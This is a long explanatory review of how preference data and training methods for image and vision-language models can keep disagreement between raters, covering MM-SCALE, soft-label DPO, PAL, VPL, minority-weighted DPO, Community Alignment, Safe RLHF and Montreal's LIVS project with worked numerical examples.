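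A score near 50 per cent doesn't necessarily mean that a model gets the order wrong nearly half the time. If it gives equal ratings to half of the pairs and orders three-quarters of the rest correctly, it scores

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625

Park and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made models concentrate their answers on fewer ratings, which creates more ties. They acknowledge that asking a model directly which of two actions is more acceptable might get better results.

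However, people had to use the same five numbers and did better than the models. Park and colleagues used two of the three raters to decide which action was preferable and checked whether the third agreed, repeating this for each rater. The raters scored 71.8 per cent. When the researchers removed actions whose ratings had a standard deviation above 1, the raters' score rose to 79.9 per cent and the best model's to 66.4. Other ways of filtering out disputed actions still left a gap of at least 12 points between the raters and the best model. Disagreement between raters therefore lowers both human and model scores but doesn't account for the models' poor results.

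### Models that describe the picture but judge the text

Part of the problem is how the models combine pictures with words. They did worst on pairs where one action's rating depended on the image alone and the other's depended on the image and text together. On these pairs, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 40 and 44 per cent. The margins of error include 50 per cent, so the models may have been guessing.

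Park and colleagues also examined the models' explanations. They used GPT-4o to classify each verdict as depending on the image, the text or both, and compared these classifications with the raters' labels. When raters had needed the image, between 54 and 79 per cent of the explanations relied on the text alone or on no particular evidence.

The figures for individual models are less reliable than that overall range. In the main results, Claude Opus 4.7 ignored the image most often, at 79 per cent, while LLaVA-OneVision was among the best at 55 per cent. In a separate sample of 500 actions, Claude's rate was 55 per cent and LLaVA's was 77. GPT-4o is also an imperfect judge, agreeing with people on 71.5 per cent of a sample of explanations.

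A more direct test by Park and colleagues supports the general finding. They replaced the picture with a grey patch in cases where the model's explanation had seemed to depend on it, and asked again. The rating moved by a point or more in only 31 to 44 per cent of cases, compared with 49 to 66 per cent when they replaced the text in cases where the explanation had depended on the text. A model can therefore describe a scene accurately and still give a plausible rating that has little to do with the scene. A yes-or-no test would have missed many of these failures, because a guess based on the text often gets the broad verdict right.

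### An average of three people is still one answer

Averaging graded ratings still hides disagreement between raters. If three raters give one action 4, 4 and 4 and another 2, 5 and 5, both actions have a mean of 4, even though one rater thinks the second is probably wrong.

The February edition went further and removed actions whose ratings had a standard deviation above 1.2. With three raters and a five-point scale, this removes exactly those actions on which two raters were at least three points apart. For example, an action rated 2, 5 and 5 is removed, while one rated 3, 5 and 5 is kept. So the models never trained on cases that one rater found fairly bad and another found entirely acceptable, which are the cases most important to include in a plural dataset.

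The later edition improves by keeping disputed actions, but its target is still the mean rating, and it counts some minority views as errors. If three raters give one action 5, 5 and 2 and another 3, 3 and 3, the means differ by a full point, so Park and colleagues treat the preference for the first action as clear. But the third rater prefers the second action, and a model that agrees with her gets no credit.

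Agreement on MM-SCALE's ratings is high, at 0.74 out of a possible 1, but raters may still disagree about some actions. This kind of measure compares disagreement over each action with the spread of ratings across all actions. A dataset that ranges from theft to returning stolen goods will therefore score well even if its raters split over the cases in between.

Park and colleagues acknowledge this in the later edition, where they call MM-SCALE a descriptive benchmark of one group's consensus. That description fits both editions. The five-point scale is useful because it adds detail about how acceptable an action is on average, but it doesn't record how people's judgments differ.

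Graded data could preserve more if developers didn't average the ratings. In the example with ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 2, 5, 5, suppose the same three people rated both actions and are listed in the same order. One rater prefers the first action and two prefer the second. If a model were trained with ListMLE on these three rankings separately, the loss would be lowest when the second action scored about 0.69 higher than the first, which corresponds to a two-thirds chance that a rater prefers the second. The model would then learn the split, whereas averaging produces a tie. Ranking each person's answers separately also avoids assuming that one rater's 4 means the same as another's.

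It would still lose the dissenter's rating of 2 for the second action. A soft label over the five ratings would keep that rating, although each of the three raters would account for a third of the label. Neither would show whether the same person dissents from one picture to the next, which requires linking each rating to its rater. Park and colleagues suggest using MORALE to collect judgements from different cultural and expert communities. These would make the dataset more plural only if they were no longer averaged together.

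## Can one model learn the preferences of different people?

A model trained on each rater's ranking separately can learn that two-thirds of people prefer one action, but not who those people are. Developers can instead train on vote shares, fit a preference model to each person, or change how much minority votes count. Vote shares and personal models both preserve some disagreement, whereas the main image study on changing vote weights reduces the influence of minority votes. One model can learn several people's tastes in images, but the evidence for this doesn't extend to moral judgement.

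### Training on a vote share

Suppose that 60 per cent of raters prefer picture A to picture B for the prompt x. Ordinary DPO accepts only one winner per pair. To use the vote share, write m for the score gap that DPO calculates from the model's probabilities:

m = β · [ log(π_θ(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − log(π_θ(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)) ]

The soft-label loss then counts both possible winners, in proportion to the share p of raters who chose A:

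L = −p · log σ(m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−m)

The slope of this loss with respect to the gap m is σ(m) − p, so training raises the gap while σ(m) is below p and lowers it while σ(m) is above p. It stops when the two are equal, at m = ln(p / (1 − p)). The resulting gap is about 0.41 for a 60–40 split, 1.39 for an 80–20 split, and 0 for an even split.

A majority label sets p to 1, so the slope is σ(m) − 1. This stays below zero however large the gap becomes, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. The size of the slope falls from 0.4 at a gap of 0.41 to about 0.05 at a gap of 3.

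Developers don't need a new algorithm for this, because ordinary DPO has the same average loss if they enter every vote as a separate example, so that A wins 60 times and B wins 40 times. They lose the split only if they take a majority vote first.

Diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise in many steps, need an approximate version of this gap. *When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang et al.) describes how Diffusion-DPO adds noise to both pictures and measures how accurately the model predicts that noise, compared with its frozen copy. The gap grows when the model's predictions improve more for A than for B. This loss could include a vote share in the same way.

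A gap of 0.41 doesn't mean that the model will produce A 60 per cent of the time, because the gap includes β as a multiplier. Suppose the original model was equally likely to produce either picture and β is 0.1. The bracket in the formula for m must reach about 4.05, which makes A about 58 times as likely as B. The outputs would follow the 60–40 split only if β were 1. A soft label makes the model's scores match the raters' split, but a developer who wants distributional pluralism still has to check the outputs.

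Soft labels also need several votes on the same pair, which most image datasets don't have. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) lists one rating per image for ImageReward's data and about two for Pick-a-Pic. NormLens has up to five votes, which still give only a rough estimate of how the population is split. Five random people would produce exactly three votes for A 31 per cent of the time if the population were evenly split, and 20 per cent of the time if it were split 80–20 in favour of A.

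### A position for each person

A soft label still gives A and B one score each. In 2024, Chen and colleagues designed PAL to give each person their own scores without training a separate network per person. PAL builds on the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. That model treats options as points in a space and assumes that people prefer the option closer to their own ideal point.

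PAL takes the numbers that a pretrained model such as CLIP uses to represent a prompt and a picture, and a small network f moves them into a space where distance matches people's choices. Everyone shares this network. Everyone also shares K prototypes, q₁ to q_K, which are typical ideal points that PAL learns from the data. Person i has only a set of weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1. Her ideal point is the weighted mix of the prototypes:

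a_i = w_i1 · q₁ + … + w_iK · q_K

With a logistic link, the probability that she prefers picture A to picture B is

P_i(A over B) = σ( ‖f(B) − f(a_i)‖² − ‖f(A) − f(a_i)‖² )

where ‖ ‖² is a squared distance. The probability is above one half when A is closer to her ideal point.

For example, suppose the space is a single line from restrained to shocking pictures, and f leaves every point where it is. The prototypes are at 0 and 4. One person has weights of 0.75 and 0.25, which put her at 1, and another has the reverse weights, which put him at 3. Picture A is at 1.5 and picture B is at 2.5. For the person at 1, the squared distances are 0.25 to A and 2.25 to B. The difference is 2, so she prefers A with probability σ(2), or 0.88. For the person at 3, the distances are swapped, so he prefers A with probability 0.12.

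A pooled model learns from an average of 0.5, so it gives the two pictures equal scores, just as it would if both people had chosen at random.

### Placing a new person

For a new person, PAL freezes the network and the prototypes and learns only that person's K weights. Until the person has answered something, PAL can use the average weights of the people in its training data.

Suppose she compares four pairs like the one above and chooses the picture at 1.5 three times. Her best-fitting position a satisfies σ(4 − 2a) = 0.75, which puts her at about 1.45, with weights of 0.64 and 0.36. If she had compared only one pair and chosen the picture at 1.5, the best fit would put all her weight on the prototype at 0. Fitting to very few answers can make a person look more extreme than she is.

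Chen and colleagues prove that, for a version of PAL with a linear network, the number of answers needed from each person grows with the number of prototypes rather than with the much larger number of dimensions in the picture's representation. This is PAL's main advantage over fitting a complete model to each person.

PAL can't place anyone outside the range of its prototypes, a limit its developers acknowledge. In the example, it would assign an ideal point of 4 to someone whose true ideal point is 5. Asked to choose between pictures at 4 and 5.5, she would pick the one at 4 with probability 0.32, but PAL would predict 0.90. This is a serious weakness for moral preferences, because PAL misplaces people whose views fall outside the range it learned from its training data.

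Wu and Bodhwani warn that a learned component, such as a prototype, can predict choices well without matching any stable value or social group. Naming a prototype "religious raters" may therefore be misleading. They recommend checking whether the same components reappear when the data are resampled, and asking people to confirm any label.

### Did PAL find different preferences in real data?

For most of its image tests, PAL uses a version in which the ideal point depends on the prompt, since someone may like strong colours in a cartoon but not in a portrait. This version also replaces the distance with an angle.

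Chen and colleagues used Pick-a-Pic to compare PAL with PickScore, an earlier reward model trained on the same collection. On 7,804 test pairs that didn't overlap with PickScore's training data, PAL predicted 70.5 per cent of people's choices with 6.3 million trained parameters, while PickScore predicted 68.0 per cent with 986 million. PickScore did slightly better on the test set of the first edition of Pick-a-Pic, with 71.9 per cent to PAL's 71.1 per cent.

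Even with a single prototype, PAL beat the earlier model. With one prototype, everyone has the same ideal point and PAL becomes an ordinary pooled reward model, so the improvement didn't come from a better account of how people differ.

The users' preferences may have differed little. More than one user labelled 12,487 of the training pairs, and they agreed on 94 per cent of them. In the validation and test sets, they agreed on all such pairs. Chen and colleagues attribute this agreement to strict instructions, which ask raters to apply a set of criteria instead of their own preferences, and to the large share of data that comes from a few users. The picture of the girl who used to be a cat must be unusual, because it divided 25 people 18 to 7, and two people chosen at random from that group would agree only about 60 per cent of the time.

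The 2025 conference version repeats the point about a single prototype and relies on an artificial test, Pick-a-Filter, to show that PAL can learn different tastes in images. Chen and colleagues added colour filters to Pick-a-Pic images and created one group of users who prefer red tones and another who prefer blue. When there were as many filtered pairs as original ones, PAL predicted 95.2 per cent of choices, compared with 75.4 per cent for a pooled model.

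The text experiments follow the same pattern. The 2024 version used raters' actual choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The conference version paired the same kind of summaries with artificial preferences, in which a majority always preferred the longer summary and a minority the shorter one.

| Data | Origin of the disagreement | Pooled model | PAL with several prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
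| Generated images with colour filters | Added by the researchers | 75.4% | 95.2% |
| Summaries, labelled by length | Added by the researchers | 58.9% | 92.8% |
| Summaries, labelled by raters | Collected from people | 59.3% | 59.7% |

PAL can identify groups whose preferences are sharp, consistent and opposed. In the length experiment, after ten comparisons from each new person, it predicted 91.6 per cent of their choices, compared with about 55 per cent for an earlier personalised method. On real people's choices, using five prototypes instead of one improved accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The raters may have had the same taste, or their differences may have been too subtle for PAL to detect.

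### Inferring a person from her choices

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses an encoder network to turn several of a person's earlier choices into a vector. The reward model then uses this vector to score outputs for that person. The encoder estimates a range of plausible vectors instead of a single one (hence "variational"), which makes sense when a person has given only a few answers. For each new person, VPL only has to run the encoder, while PAL has to fit new weights. VPL also doesn't restrict people to mixtures of a few prototypes, although this makes a person's position harder to interpret.

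Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, compared the two methods on text. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and PRISM, a dataset focused on values and controversial opinions. They kept only comparisons on which five model judges strongly disagreed, because personal preferences might matter in those cases. The median user tested had about seven comparisons in Chatbot Arena and 22 in PRISM.

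| Data | Underlying model | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Llama 3.2 3B | 56.7% ± 5.8 | 60.6% ± 5.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% ± 5.7 | 56.7% ± 5.8 |
| PRISM | Llama 3.2 3B | 58.3% ± 1.8 | 56.8% ± 1.8 |
| PRISM | Llama 3.1 8B | 58.2% ± 1.8 | 54.2% ± 1.7 |

VPL did better on PRISM with the larger model, and the other differences are within the margins of error. Neither method scored far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. PAL's 95 per cent on colour filters therefore gives little idea of how well it would predict real people's opinions on contested questions.

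A developer can also put the person's vector into the generating model. *PRISM-X* (2026), another study of text models, adds a learned vector for each user to the beginning of the input. Each vector is a weighted mix of shared vectors, much like PAL's prototypes. New users all get the same generic vector, so they don't benefit from personalisation until the model has trained on their choices.

### Generators that learn one person's taste

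The simplest way to personalise an image generator is to add a variable for the user to the DPO loss. In Personalized Preference Fine-tuning (PPD; Dang et al., 2025), a vision-language model turns a few of a user's choices into a vector u. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) explains that PPD feeds this vector into the image generator, which it then trains with DPO. The probability of an image y given a prompt x changes from π(y | x) to π(y | x, u), so the same prompt can produce different images for different people.

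The generator may learn to ignore the user's vector. *Premier* (2026) reports that training with the ordinary diffusion loss made its personal component rely too much on the prompt, and different users got similar pictures. *Premier* therefore uses each user's vector to adjust how the generator processes every part of the prompt.

*Personalized Image Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collaborative Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) edits images to suit a user's preferences, drawing on those of people with similar tastes. In one example, it adds unicorns and rainbows to helmets and guitars for a user labelled "Imaginative Child". *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) learns a small personal reward model from a user's past choices and uses it to guide the image generator without retraining it. Its pictures won 63 per cent of comparisons with the generator's unpersonalised pictures.

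*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a person's taste in words. One model generates explanations of why the user preferred each earlier picture, and another uses them to infer the user's criteria and judge new pictures. This could suit moral preferences, where the reason for a verdict matters as much as the verdict. However, the explanations are guesses. If a rater votes against reading at a concert, the model might attribute the vote to concern for the musicians when the rater was thinking of the audience.

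Maerten and colleagues ran the most informative of these studies, because they collected many ratings of the same images from real people. About 200 people rated 5,077 generated images for aesthetic quality, with 15 ratings per image. The researchers trained a reward model that receives the picture, the prompt, the rater's demographic details and a vector learned for that rater. For a new person, the model starts from 15 images she has rated, finds the five people in the training data with the most similar visual preferences, and blends their vectors. Like PAL, it can represent a new person only as a mixture of tastes it learned in training.

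Across all pairs, the model predicted 66.3 per cent of new people's choices, compared with 64.3 per cent for HPSv3, a reward model with one score for everybody, so most of its success comes from tastes that people share. To isolate individual tastes, Maerten and colleagues examined pairs on which raters had opposite preferences. A model that gives everyone the same ranking gets exactly half of these right, because each answer matches one person's choice and not the other's. The personal model got 61.4 per cent right for people it had trained on and 55.2 per cent for new people.

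This is evidence that one model can learn conflicting preferences about images, though the effect for newcomers is small. The result is also easier to interpret than PAL's on Pick-a-Pic because it includes separate accuracy figures for disputed pairs. PAL's overall improvement on Pick-a-Pic turned out to be unrelated to personal differences.

A second experiment tested whether people preferred pictures tailored to them. The researchers used a language model to rewrite prompts until the reward model gave the resulting pictures a high score, then showed these pictures and the originals to six people from the training data. On an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, pictures tailored to the viewer scored 1,065, those tailored to other participants scored 1,038, and the originals scored 1,016. These scores imply that people would choose a picture tailored to themselves over one tailored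 to someone else about 54 times in 100. The gain from tailoring a picture to anyone in the group was nearly as large, since people would choose those pictures over the originals about 53 times in 100.

### Does minority-aware training protect minorities?

Instead of training a separate model for each person, a developer can change how much each vote counts. *When Preferences Diverge: Aligning Diffusion Models with Minority-Aware Adaptive DPO* presents a method that identifies minority votes in order to suppress them, although the title suggests a way to protect minority views.

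Each pair's weight depends on two numbers calculated from saved versions of the model: c, which is high when they contradict the pair's label, and s, the variance of their scores. The weight is

W = 1 / (1 + k₁ · s · c)

where k₁ is a constant, set to 10 for the smaller of the two image models in the study. Zhang and colleagues reason that a model learns common patterns first, so it will tend to contradict labels that come from mistakes or unusual tastes.

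For the pair on which 60 per cent of raters prefer A, suppose s is 0.5. If the saved versions lean towards A, c might be 0.1 for the votes for A and 0.9 for the votes for B, which gives those votes weights of 0.67 and 0.18. With a soft label, these weights have the same effect as changing the split from 60–40 to 85–15, and the gap at which training stops rises from 0.41 to 1.70. Because c depends on the model's predictions, an early lean towards the majority makes the minority's votes count for less as training continues.

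The method also adds a margin to the loss, and this margin is larger for pairs assumed to reflect the majority view. This pushes the model to be even more certain about those pairs, although soft labels are meant to prevent such certainty when people disagree.

The method works on the standard measures. It raised the smaller image model's score from 0.16 to 0.43 on ImageReward, a model that predicts how much people like a picture, and the score was still 0.34 with a fifth of the labels reversed. Zhang and colleagues also tried training on the majority vote of four reward models and the original human label, which scored 0.32. But these scores reflect general taste, and they never checked whether people in the minority got pictures they liked less.

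Reversing the formula so that suspicious votes count for more would amplify careless clicks as well as sincere objections, because s and c don't distinguish between the two. Even if they could be separated, someone would still have to decide how much weight a minority deserves. Choosing maximin training is one such decision, in favour of the worst-off group.

### More raters can't vote for a missing option

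Keeping every vote helps only if the options differed. In the PAL example, pictures at 1.5 and 2.5 separated the two people clearly, with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If the pictures had been at 1.9 and 2.1, the probabilities would have been 0.60 and 0.40, and a developer would need roughly eleven times as many answers from the person at 1 to estimate her position equally well. If both pictures were at 2, the answers would reveal nothing about anyone's position on that line, however many people answered.

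Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) show in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that this happens with text. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 60 everyday prompts, they wrote or selected answers that expressed different values. Most sets of answers contrasted traditional values with secular ones, or an emphasis on survival with an emphasis on self-expression. For example, someone who tells a chatbot that she is struggling with a loss might want an answer that draws on her faith or one that doesn't mention religion.

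People in every country chose widely different answers. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, and nearly all the English answers fell on the secular and self-expression side. They calculated that these answers matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

This matters for training because developers usually collect preferences by asking people to pick the best of a few answers sampled from a model. In 60 to 80 per cent of cases, the four sampled answers included no traditional answer, or none that emphasised survival. Someone who wanted such an answer had to choose between versions of an answer she didn't want, so her vote would reflect some other preference, perhaps for a shorter or politer reply.

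Using more models didn't help much. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tried four ways of steering or training a model, including DPO, on answers from PRISM, which come from 21 models. All four had difficulty learning the missing values. They then asked a single model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely. The share of sets with at least one answer expressing traditional values rose from 15 to 60 per cent on average, and for survival values it rose from 30 to 53 per cent. Training on these more varied sets improved all four methods. The percentages are approximate because GPT-4o classified the answers, and it was 80 to 91 per cent accurate on labelled examples.

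They used this approach to build the Community Alignment dataset, first released in 2025. It contains 233,319 comparisons from people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers, which is enough to estimate a vote share. Many people also judged several conversations, which helps to fit personal models. Raters explained 44 per cent of their choices in their own words.

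Zhang, Milli and colleagues studied only text, but the problem probably affects images too. If an image generator returns four pictures of the same kind of family for the prompt "a family at dinner", raters can choose only by lighting or sharpness. A developer could use a language model to write four versions of the prompt that show different customs or household roles, then generate one picture from each. The same approach could vary a vision-language model's answers, so that raters judging the concert photograph would see at least one that calls reading there rude.

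As Wu and Bodhwani put it, no training method can recover options that were never offered during data collection. So before choosing between soft labels and personal models, a developer should check whether the options cover the disagreement.

### Taste is easier than morality

None of these image experiments asked people for moral judgements.

| Method or dataset | Material | What people judged |
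|---|---|---|
| PAL, by Chen and colleagues | Generated images; text summaries | Taste, plus artificial preferences for colour and length |
| VPL, as tested by Ryan and colleagues | Text | Chatbot answers, some about values |
| Personal reward model, by Maerten and colleagues | Generated images | Aesthetic quality, after the removal of harmful images |
| Adaptive DPO, in *When Preferences Diverge* | Generated images | Taste, with other models scoring the results |
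| Community Alignment, by Zhang, Milli and colleagues | Text | Chatbot answers that express different values |

The methods don't depend on which question raters answer, so a developer could fit PAL to moral acceptability ratings of photographs. The dataset would need many answers from each person and several people per picture. DIVE has both, although its raters judged harm rather than moral acceptability. A test of this approach should compare a model with one prototype to a model with several, and report results on disputed pairs separately, to avoid the ambiguity of the Pick-a-Pic result.

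Even if the test succeeded, moral preferences would pose a problem that taste doesn't. If two people want different colours in a picture of a forest, a generator can satisfy both by giving each the version she likes. But if one person enjoys pictures that demean an ethnic group and another finds them wrong, giving each what she prefers doesn't settle the disagreement. The person who objects thinks nobody should make such pictures, and fitting a model to her preferences doesn't stop others from making them.

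## Can conflicting values be kept apart instead of merged into one score?

A personal model predicts which picture someone prefers, but it gives each picture a single score, so it can't show that the person found one picture more truthful and the other more respectful. Multi-criteria preference learning gives each value its own score and postpones the decision about how to combine them. Researchers have tried this with images and video, though mostly for values that are only partly moral. The main image project merged the values again before training.

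### One appeal, three pictures

Suppose a charity asks a text-to-image model to illustrate a famine appeal. Raters score three candidate images from 0 to 10 for how truthfully they convey the famine and how well they respect the dignity of the people shown. The last two columns give each image's weighted sum when one value has a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.3.

| Picture | Truthfulness | Dignity | Sum, favouring truthfulness | Sum, favouring dignity |
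|---|---|---|---|---|
| A starving child in close-up | 9 | 2 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| A family queuing for food | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| A smiling child with a full bowl | 2 | 9 | 4.1 | 6.9 |

The close-up wins under one weighting and the smiling child under the other, although nobody's judgement of the pictures has changed.

With a fixed weighting, the developer decides how to trade off the values before anyone sees a picture. If truthfulness has a weight of 0.7 and dignity 0.3, one extra point of truthfulness makes up for a loss of 2.3 points of dignity, no matter who the picture shows or how little dignity is left. People who object to that exchange rate have no say once the developer has chosen it. Even equal weights can favor one value. If raters judge dignity more consistently than truthfulness, the Bradley–Terry model spreads the dignity scores further apart, so dignity has more influence on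 the total.

The picture of the family in the queue also can't get the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights, even though neither of the other two pictures beats it on both values. With equal weights, the other two score 5.5 each, and any other weighting raises one of them above 5.5.

The charity can use a constraint to select the picture of the family, by requiring a dignity score of at least 4 and then picking the most truthful picture that qualifies. Someone still has to justify that minimum, because a minimum of 6 would select the smiling child instead.

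The developer can also show the charity all three pictures with both scores and let it decide. This leaves the conflict unresolved the longest, but the charity then decides for the people in the picture, whose dignity is at stake.

### A limit that holds only on average

*Safe RLHF* (2023) introduced a way of training language models under a constraint. It uses a reward model r, trained on judgements of which answer is more helpful, and a cost model c, trained on judgements of which is more harmful. The aim is the highest average reward with an average cost no higher than a limit d. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the quantity that the language model learns to maximise:

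E[ r(x, y) − λ · (c(x, y) − d) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, E is the average over both, and λ is the weight on cost. Training raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The model is still learning from a weighted sum at every moment, but the developer chooses the limit and the training procedure finds the weight.

A limit on the average score can still allow individual pictures that fall below it. Suppose the charity's model must keep average dignity at 4 or more. Leaving aside the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the best solution is to produce the close-up five times in seven and the smiling child twice in seven. Average truthfulness is then 7 and average dignity exactly 4, but 71 per cent of the pictures are close-ups, which a minimum of 4 for each picture would rule out. In real training the average covers many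 prompts, so dignified wedding pictures could offset degrading famine pictures.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that replace the average limit with stricter ones. Its own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model produces an answer, which should make the balance easier to revise.

### Separate judgements of helpfulness and harm

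In *SafeSora*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected separate judgements of how helpful and how harmful generated videos were. Their dataset has 14,711 prompts, 57,333 videos and 51,691 comparisons. For each pair, crowdworkers chose the more helpful video after considering how well it followed the prompt, how correct and informative it was, and how good it looked. They also marked any of 12 types of harm in each video and chose the less harmful one.

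For prompts that might lead to harmful videos, the choice of the more helpful video conflicted with the choice of the less harmful one in 53.39 per cent of comparisons. Dai and colleagues describe this as a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, but two unrelated judgements would conflict half the time, so the figure mainly suggests that these two are almost unrelated. Even so, a single label would have overridden one of them in more than half of these pairs.

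Dai and colleagues wanted crowdworkers to use their own understanding of harm, but they discarded as noise any answer that rated a video with a harm tag as less harmful than one without. One of the tags is for debated social issues, and a crowdworker could sincerely apply it to a video of a peaceful protest without thinking the video harmful.

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the constraint method to vision-language models. Its dataset, BeaverTails-V, records separate preferences for helpfulness and safety on each pair of answers, and grades harm as minor, moderate or severe. The pictures matter more than in some earlier safety data. When Qwen2-VL 7B received the picture as well as the text, its share of unsafe answers rose from 3.6 to 27.6 per cent on BeaverTails-V, and from 4.0 to 10.8 per cent on SPA-VL.

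Ji and colleagues report that their method improved safety by 34.2 per cent and helpfulness by 34.3 per cent, so improving one didn't require worsening the other. They also found the training "highly unstable". When it stalled, they often couldn't tell whether the cause was the data, the settings or the constraint. They added what they call a budget bound to make training more stable.

Ji and colleagues also found that labels were inconsistent, because annotators focused on different parts of an image and interpreted it differently. They introduced the severity grades partly to reduce this inconsistency. That makes sense for a safety filter, but some of the inconsistency may have been disagreement that a plural dataset should keep. Ji and colleagues also cite evidence that GPT-4o labels data as accurately as people do. But Dai and colleagues found that GPT-4o's agreement with crowdworkers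 on video preferences was low and fell towards chance as it received more frames.

Both projects use visual material, involve training and keep values separate, but they separate only two values, one of which is how useful the output is to the person asking.

### Six criteria from Montreal

In *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) let local people choose the values. They contacted 100 community organisations in Montreal and worked with 30 of them for two years, including a Congolese community centre, an LGBTQ+ centre and several women's groups. In six workshops, 28 participants compared photographs of existing public spaces and suggested 634 concepts for describing an inclusive one. The project team merged these into 35, which participants then ranked and refined into six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

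These criteria are only partly moral. Inclusivity covers exclusionary design and support for religious needs, and accessibility covers ramps and clear signs, so both raise questions of fairness. Comfort is mostly about seating, shade and noise, and someone can prefer the shadier of two squares without thinking the other is unfair to anybody.

Residents wrote 440 prompts with the help of architects and computer scientists, and GPT-4o generated about 2,910 more. Stable Diffusion XL, an open text-to-image model, produced up to 20 images for each prompt. The researchers kept the four that differed most, which made annotators more likely to see a real alternative.

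Only 18 people did the annotation. They saw two images at a time with three of the six criteria, chosen at random, and rated the pair on each criterion using a slider that ran from −1 (left image much better) to +1 (right image much better), with 0 as neutral. The training set contains 35,510 of these comparisons, or about 2,000 per person. The data give a detailed picture of the annotators' views, but 18 people are too few to represent the members of 30 organisations, let alone the population of Montreal.

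### How six criteria became one label

Mushkani and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL with DPO, which needs one winner per pair, so they converted the slider positions to "left" or "right" and took a majority vote across the three criteria. This vote merges the values within each person's answer before training pools the answers of different people.

Suppose a resident finds the left-hand square slightly more comfortable and slightly more inviting, and moves both sliders to −0.1. The left-hand square also has steps she can't climb, so she moves the accessibility slider to +1. Each slider counts as one vote, so the left-hand square wins two to one, and the model learns that the square she can't enter is better. Adding up the slider positions would instead favour the right-hand square by 0.8.

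The random choice of criteria can also decide the training label, even though her opinion stays the same. If she prefers the left image on three of the six criteria and the right image on the other three, 10 of the 20 possible sets of three criteria give a majority for the left and 10 for the right.

Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that the vote hides conflicts between criteria and can obscure which criterion drove a choice. They could have kept a two-to-one split as a soft label, or trained on each criterion separately. They did train some models on a single criterion, but compare them with the others only through example pictures. Keeping a value separate also doesn't guarantee that an image model learns what it means. When a prompt asked for a shopping mall with wide aisles, ramps and accessible restrooms, the model trained only on accessibility added more stairs.

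### Did the training work?

In the test, people compared images from the trained model with images from the original model. About 700 judgements favoured the trained model, 300 favoured the original, and 1,100 were neutral. Mushkani and colleagues give a total of 2,200, but these counts add up to 2,100, the total in lead researcher Rashid Mushkani's 2026 dissertation, *The urban right to AI*.

Of the judgements that expressed a preference, 70 per cent favoured the trained model, so DPO moved it towards what these residents wanted. But the training made no clear difference in just over half of all judgements. Comfort and invitingness, which had the most training annotations, improved most, while inclusivity and diversity received more neutral answers. The trained model drew clearer walkways and more seating, but it didn't reliably add ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages.

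Most of the people who preferred the trained model had helped create the criteria. Two participants who joined after the main workshops showed no clear preference. Mushkani and colleagues suggest that workshop participants may have learned to notice the improvements. Two people are too few to establish this, and a test with residents who had no part in the project would be more convincing.

### What does a neutral answer mean?

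Mushkani argues in the dissertation that cities shouldn't try to train neutral answers away. He says they may occur because the picture shows nothing relevant to the criterion, the two images offer different but equally acceptable trade-offs, or the prompt was too vague to produce a real contrast. If a criterion draws many neutral answers, he wants the city to discuss it with residents and to stop using the pictures as evidence on that point.

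He similarly presents the majority vote as something DPO required, and as an example of how training can collapse multiple criteria into one even when the average result improves. For decisions about real places, he recommends keeping a record for each criterion. A public "value register" would list which criteria people broadly agree on and which remain contested, and a "disagreement log" would record who differed and why. The dissertation also describes LIVS as preserving neutral and conflicting preferences, which is true of the dataset but not of the model, because the training labels contained neither.

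To find out whether neutral answers reflect contested values or just poor pictures, Mushkani checked whether they were more common for similar-looking or low-quality images. They were, but people still gave many neutral answers on inclusivity and diversity when the images were good and clearly different. He takes this as a sign that these values are contested. It could equally mean that nothing in the pictures bears on inclusivity, since two public squares can look very different without either showing who is welcome. The annotation guide's instruction to ignore anyone shown in the scene may have added to the problem, because the project's definition of diversity includes the representation of different groups.

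A neutral answer also differs from disagreement between people. When half the residents choose the left image and half choose the right, they disagree even though nobody is neutral. Residents who are all neutral may agree that the difference doesn't matter.

### A model that keeps values and groups apart

Another project in the dissertation, Street Review, comes closer to keeping conflicting values separate. Twelve people rated 120 photographs of 20 Montreal streets for accessibility, inclusivity, practicality and aesthetics. Mushkani then trained a model that predicts 28 scores for a photograph: one for each of the four criteria in each of six identity groups, plus four overall scores.

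Merging the ratings into one score would hide differences between streets. Inclusivity had a correlation of 0.55 with accessibility, so a street that does well on one will often do well on the other. But practicality and aesthetics were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), and averaging them could give an ugly, useful street the same score as a beautiful, impractical one.

The model explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores on test images, but Mushkani set aside only nine of the 60 photographed locations for testing. He also copied the ratings of 120 photographs onto 15,000 video-like frames of the same places. The twelve raters were spread over six groups, so each group's scores come from very few people. The design is still useful for moral data because it doesn't require anyone to choose weights in advance. The model predicts ratings for existing streets and doesn't generate images.

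### Learning which moral values a picture contains

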